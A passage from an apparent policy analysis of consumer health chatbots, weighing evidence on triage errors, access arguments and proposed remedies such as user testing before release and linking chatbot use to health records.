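|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of measuring health effects | Applies in full, since no rule requires it and few funders pay for it | Best |
| Makers prove only what buyers ask about | Hospitals ask about savings and revenue | Good |
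| Trials need too many people | Effects on health may be small, but records make follow-up cheap | Partial |
| The tool has no single purpose | The purpose is clear, though results vary between hospitals | Partial |
| Models change too fast | Researchers have tested other tools that change as fast | Weak |
| Nobody can see the outcome | Hospitals can | Poor |

Angus and colleagues add that hospitals seldom evaluate organizational changes, with or without AI. Hospitals could randomize such changes cheaply, as insurers and other businesses do, but rarely try. Angus and colleagues suggest that managers may dislike experiments or think them unnecessary. This supports ranking responsibility and incentives first among the explanations, because the data were available but rarely used.

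Data access ranks last among the reasons so few people start a study, but it matters a great deal once someone has decided to do one. A hospital could quickly start studying its scheduling software using its own records. The maker of a free symptom app would first have to find out what had happened to its users, and might hear back from fewer than two in 100.

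## Judging risks and benefits while evidence is thin

People are already deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a symptom, but most of the studies needed to show whether it helps have not been done. One shortcut is to rely on the better evidence on clinicians' tools. Handler lists several good results from 2025. German radiologists who could consult AI found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms, and primary care clinicians read lung function tests more accurately with AI's help. In randomized trials, doctors who used AI alongside their usual resources made better treatment decisions than doctors who had only those resources.

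### Whether evidence from clinics carries over to patients

The argument for applying results from clinicians to patients is that much the same language models run the tools for clinicians and the chatbots on people's phones, so both have the same medical knowledge. That knowledge improved clinicians' decisions, so it should improve patients' decisions too, and perhaps by more, because patients know less to begin with.

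The claim about shared knowledge is roughly true of language models, but not of mammogram software, which patients don't use at home. The argument also depends on clinics and homes being alike in ways they are not.

In a clinic, a professional decides what to tell the software. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) that doctors learn to pick out the few facts that matter from a hundred, while patients have no reason to know which symptom or medicine is important. He expects tools for patients to become more like doctors and ask questions before they answer. Medical records could also supply some of the missing information. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), US adults can now let the chatbot use records of their medications,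 test results and recent visits. But the company warns that a record may still list a medicine the person has stopped taking, and records don't include symptoms that have just started.

A clinician also checks the software's answer, however imperfectly, while at home the only check is the person who asked.

Serious illness is rarer among people using a chatbot on their phones than among patients in an emergency department, so a larger share of the chatbot's warnings will be false, as with the watch alerts. If a tool recognizes 83% of emergencies and wrongly sends 5% of other users to hospital, about four in five of its warnings are right when one user in five has an emergency, but only about one in seven is right when one user in 100 does.

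Finally, these studies compared AI with clinicians' usual resources, but a patient's alternative could be almost anything. IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice* reports a King's College London survey of more than 2,000 people, in which 15% said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing a general practitioner or another NHS service. People's reasons for turning to chatbots included convenience (46%), uncertainty about whether the problem was serious enough for a doctor (39%), and long NHS waits (25%). Someone who used a chatbot for convenience could perhaps have seen a doctor that week, unlike someone on a long waiting list.

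Errors found when clinicians use a model are more likely to apply to patients than successes are. A model that suggests the wrong dose after a clinician has described the case fully and accurately will probably suggest the wrong dose to a patient too. But if it suggests the right dose to the clinician, a patient may still describe the case poorly or misuse the answer. A finding that a tool didn't help clinicians is also less likely to apply to patients. A Kenyan clinical officer already knows much of what the software can say, while a person with no training and no clinic nearby might have more to gain.

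### An estimate with invented numbers

A rough calculation can show which missing facts matter most. Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million questions about symptoms, and 1% of those questions, or 100,000, involve a true emergency. Both numbers are invented, but 10 million symptom questions may be less than a week's worth, since OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

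Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the same four cases with different answer formats and got rates of 17% and 50% for how often a chatbot advises waiting in an emergency. At those rates, 100,000 emergencies would lead to 17,000 or 50,000 wrong answers.

A wrong answer does not always harm someone. Many of the replies counted in the 50% told the patient to be seen the same day, and a doctor rated 20 of 23 replies as clinically safe in a deliberately difficult sample from the whole test. The number of wrong answers also does not account for what people would have done without the chatbot.

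1. Suppose that 60% of the people with an emergency would have gone to hospital anyway. Without the chatbot, 60,000 get emergency care.
2. Suppose that everyone follows the chatbot's advice. If it under-triages 17% of emergencies, 83,000 people get emergency care, which is 23,000 more than without it.
3. If it under-triages 50%, then 50,000 people get emergency care, which is 10,000 fewer.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

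| Share who would have gone anyway | Change in people getting emergency care, 17% under-triage | Change, 50% under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43,000 more | 10,000 more |
| 60% | 23,000 more | 10,000 fewer |
| 90% | 7,000 fewer | 40,000 fewer |

In this calculation, the chatbot does net harm once more than 83% of people would have gone anyway, or more than 50% at the higher error rate. These thresholds fall if people believe reassurance more readily than alarm. For example, if everyone told to wait does so, but only half of those told to go are persuaded to change their plans, the thresholds fall to 71% and 33%.

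Nobody has measured that share. The control group in the UK experiment comes closest, but its members were judging invented cases. Ethan Goh, who leads the ARISE network, says in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may use a chatbot differently when the question is about their own health.

If the chatbot sends 1% of the other 9.9 million people to an emergency department when they would have stayed at home, it causes 99,000 needless visits. At 5% it causes 495,000, which is more than all US emergency departments handle in a day. In the case where 23,000 more people with emergencies get care, there are about four needless visits for each of them at the 1% rate and 22 at the 5% rate. Many people would accept either number to catch a heart attack, but crowded departments treat everyone more slowly, including people with emergencies.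 The chatbot could also reduce needless visits by reassuring people who would otherwise have gone.

Evidence on needless visits is as thin as evidence on missed ones. When models answered in prose in the rerun by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the scorers judged the advice too urgent 170 times and not urgent enough 137 times. For cases with symptoms only, which are closer to what people at home can describe, the counts were 94 and 103. Bean and colleagues did not find that people with chatbots rated their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did. They still want researchers to watch for this, because developers have a reason to make chatbots cautious and needless requests could overwhelm health services.

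The available data can't show whether chatbots get more or fewer people with emergencies into care. Better tests of accuracy would narrow the range between 17% and 50%, but they would not show what people would have done without a chatbot.

### What evidence to require, and when

Bean and colleagues want developers to test chatbots with real users before releasing them for health care. Developers would start with invented cases, which put nobody at risk, and move to more realistic conditions once a chatbot did well. Their own experiment is the best argument for this, because exam scores and simulated patients did not predict how well real users would do. Such tests are also cheap for a large company. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, although the doctors' and researchers' time would cost far more.

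Isaac Kohane, who chairs the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, said in the announcement from Mount Sinai that "independent evaluation should be routine, not optional."

Companies do test their products. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and the company says physicians also tested Health in ChatGPT extensively before its release. But these physicians grade answers, so they could not discover, for example, that people with asthma forget to mention how often they have used their inhaler.

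A serious objection to testing before release is that models change so often that each update would need a new experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that is easier to repeat, in which the chatbot can ask questions and researchers write the patient's answers in advance. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. Scripted answers are always clear, however, so this test would still miss the confusion of real patients.

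According to Handler, the ARISE report puts more weight on what happens after release. It calls for evidence from ordinary use that measures health outcomes instead of engagement, and for clearer routes from a chatbot to human care. The JAMA Summit report by Angus and colleagues takes a similar position. Some harms, such as the months of worsening advice alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, would appear only in ordinary use.

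Evidence from ordinary use can easily mislead when patients are not randomly assigned to use a tool or go without it. *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of policy proposals from OpenAI, cites a study of more than 155,000 adults who were eligible for medication that prevents HIV. Among patients offered a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, those who engaged with it started the medication at three times the rate of those who did not, and they kept 66% of their appointments, compared with 54%. But the patients who engaged were probably more interested in the medication already. A fairer test would offer the chatbot to a random half of patients and compare the two halves, including patients who were offered it but never used it.

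Wachter is the best-known advocate of giving patients wide access to AI health tools now. In his New York Times essay, excerpted in Up@dawn 2.0's *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026), he quotes an old saying, "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he says that Americans without good insurance often can't see a doctor and end up in the emergency department. He imagines a choice between a psychiatrist at $300 an hour and a chatbot at $20 a month, and asks whether the chatbot is good enough.

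Answering that question requires evidence, which Wachter does not want to skip. His essay calls for regulation to ensure that patient-facing tools for diagnosis and psychotherapy are accurate and effective, so he is closer to Kohane than its title suggests.

Developers make the access argument too. OpenAI says in its proposals that for many users care is far away, closed for the night or hard to navigate. According to its January report, people in underserved rural areas send nearly 600,000 health messages a week, and seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours.

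The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, and a clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of them. If people asked questions at a steady rate while awake, 64% of the questions would come when the clinic was closed.

According to Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, both OpenAI and Microsoft say a chatbot's advice should not replace a doctor's. That is sensible for people who have a doctor, but it is in tension with the companies' access argument, which is about people who don't. For them, the chatbot's advice is the only advice, whatever the company intends.

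Mason Marks, a health law professor quoted in CHCF's *Dr. Google Meets Its Match*, says that aiming only to beat "Dr. Google" is disappointing, and he worries that companies will steer patients towards particular drugs or services. In the UK experiment, the 2024 chatbots did not beat "Dr. Google". Sariahmed and Shi (2026), two health workers who answered Wachter's essay in The Nation, write that US health care needs many things, but not a takeover by AI companies.

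Some doctors would separate safe uses from dangerous ones. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, considers chatbots helpful for low-stakes tasks such as translating jargon, summarizing test results and preparing questions for a visit. Lin also includes brainstorming the causes of a symptom, which can quickly turn into deciding whether to see a doctor. People may not keep these uses apart. OpenAI found that more than 70% of its early testers' health conversations took place outside the space it had built for such conversations.

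Of these positions, the case for user tests before release seems the hardest to rebut, because the tests are affordable and would not take existing chatbots away from anyone. The access argument is strong for people who would otherwise get no care, but its advocates assume that many users are in that position, and nobody has measured how many are. Even strict rules would come late, because many people already use chatbots for health information. In a KFF survey cited in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), 29% of US adults said they do so at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

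### What each remedy would settle

The proposed remedies differ in which of the two unknowns they could measure.

| Remedy | What people would have done otherwise | Who went to care needlessly | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with real users before launch | Partly, from a control group with invented cases | Partly, with the same limit | Researchers run some; US rules don't require them for general chatbots |
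| Researchers' access to chat logs | Only if the user mentions it | No, because logs end when the app closes | Public collections exist, but companies hold most logs |
| Linking consenting users to health records | Only if users state their plans first | Yes, for visits in the linked records | US adults can connect records to ChatGPT since July, for their own use |
| Harm reports from the public | No | No | General chatbots have no equivalent of the FDA's device database |
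| Public funding | Depends on the study it pays for | Depends on the study | A US program for a heart-care agent began in January |

The most informative design would combine two of these. Before answering, a chatbot could ask consenting users what they plan to do, and researchers could then check the users' records to see what they did. The Portuguese study of the symptom checker Ada did this on a small scale. If a million users each asked one question about a symptom and 1% had an emergency, researchers could follow 10,000 emergencies, of which the chatbot would have under-triaged 1,700 or 5,000.

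ChatGPT's new connection to medical records makes such a study technically possible, but OpenAI built the connection to personalize answers and has not announced a study. The company promises not to use connected records to train its models or target advertisements. Many people might refuse to share their records with researchers, since Tanatarova reports that 51% of Americans in a Pew survey worried about the privacy and security of their data when health care uses AI. Volunteers would also need records to connect, so researchers would learn least about people who have no doctor.

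Harm reports would not show how often harm occurs, for the same reasons that lawsuits don't. They could still reveal a pattern early, such as several people stopping the same medicine on a chatbot's advice. A company could then test its model on that question within days.

OpenAI's proposals would mostly add evidence about clinics. The company suggests government pilots in Medicare, Medicaid and public hospitals, with regular public reports on waiting times, costs and health outcomes. It also wants regulatory sandboxes, in which health systems and clinicians try out AI for a limited time and regulators can stop a trial that looks dangerous. Both are reasonable, but neither would include people using ChatGPT at home. OpenAI's main proposal for patients is easier access to their own data, and it does not offer to publish what happens to patients afterwards.

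One remedy that began in 2026 aims to reduce harm without waiting for better evidence. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *World first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* invites the public to help write the Health Chatbot Users' Guide, which is based on the assumption that people will use chatbots anyway. The team says the tools exist in a "governance vacuum" that leaves users to tell sound advice from false on their own. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, also wants to teach the public how to use these tools.

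A guide could list the facts to include in a first message, such as where the pain is, when it started and which medicines the person takes. This could help with the most common problem in the UK experiment's transcripts, but it would probably do less to help people choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the experiment and giving half of the participants the guide.

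### Who bears the uncertainty

People without a doctor have the most to gain from a good chatbot, but they are also the least protected if its advice is wrong. TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?* (2026) cites figures of 100 million Americans without a usual source of care and an average wait of 31 days to see a provider. In the estimate above, these people are the least likely to have sought care without the chatbot, which counts in its favor. But good advice to see a doctor helps only if they can afford to follow it, and if the advice is wrong, they may have no later appointment at which a doctor could correct it.

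People who turn to chatbots because they struggle to get care are likely to be missing from the evidence. A study based on hospital records will include few of them, and a clinic's test of a chatbot on its own patients will include none. Nicole Lamoureux, who heads the US association of free and charitable clinics, told TechTarget that clinics should not ignore chatbots but that the country also has to make insurance easier to get and afford. Free clinics could be a good place to run a trial because their patients are closer to this group.

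Bean and colleagues recruited only English speakers, and the Mount Sinai team has left use in other languages for future research. A chatbot that answers in someone's own language might serve them much better than a clinic where nobody speaks it. It might also miss emergencies more often when people describe symptoms with idioms rare in its training data. A company could check this at little cost by having doctors translate the vignettes it already uses and comparing results across languages, although this would again test the chatbot's answers and not how people use it.

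Teenagers are also missing from most of these studies. The UK experiment and the trials of Therabot and Limbic Care enrolled adults, and the Mount Sinai researchers plan to study children's care later. Wachter, though optimistic, calls the stories of mental health chatbots harming teenagers "awful" and cites them as a reason for standards. OpenAI lets only people aged 18 and over connect their medical records, which protects younger users' privacy. But a 15-year-old can still ask ChatGPT about a symptom or a dose without connecting any records, and a study based on connected records would not include that teenager.
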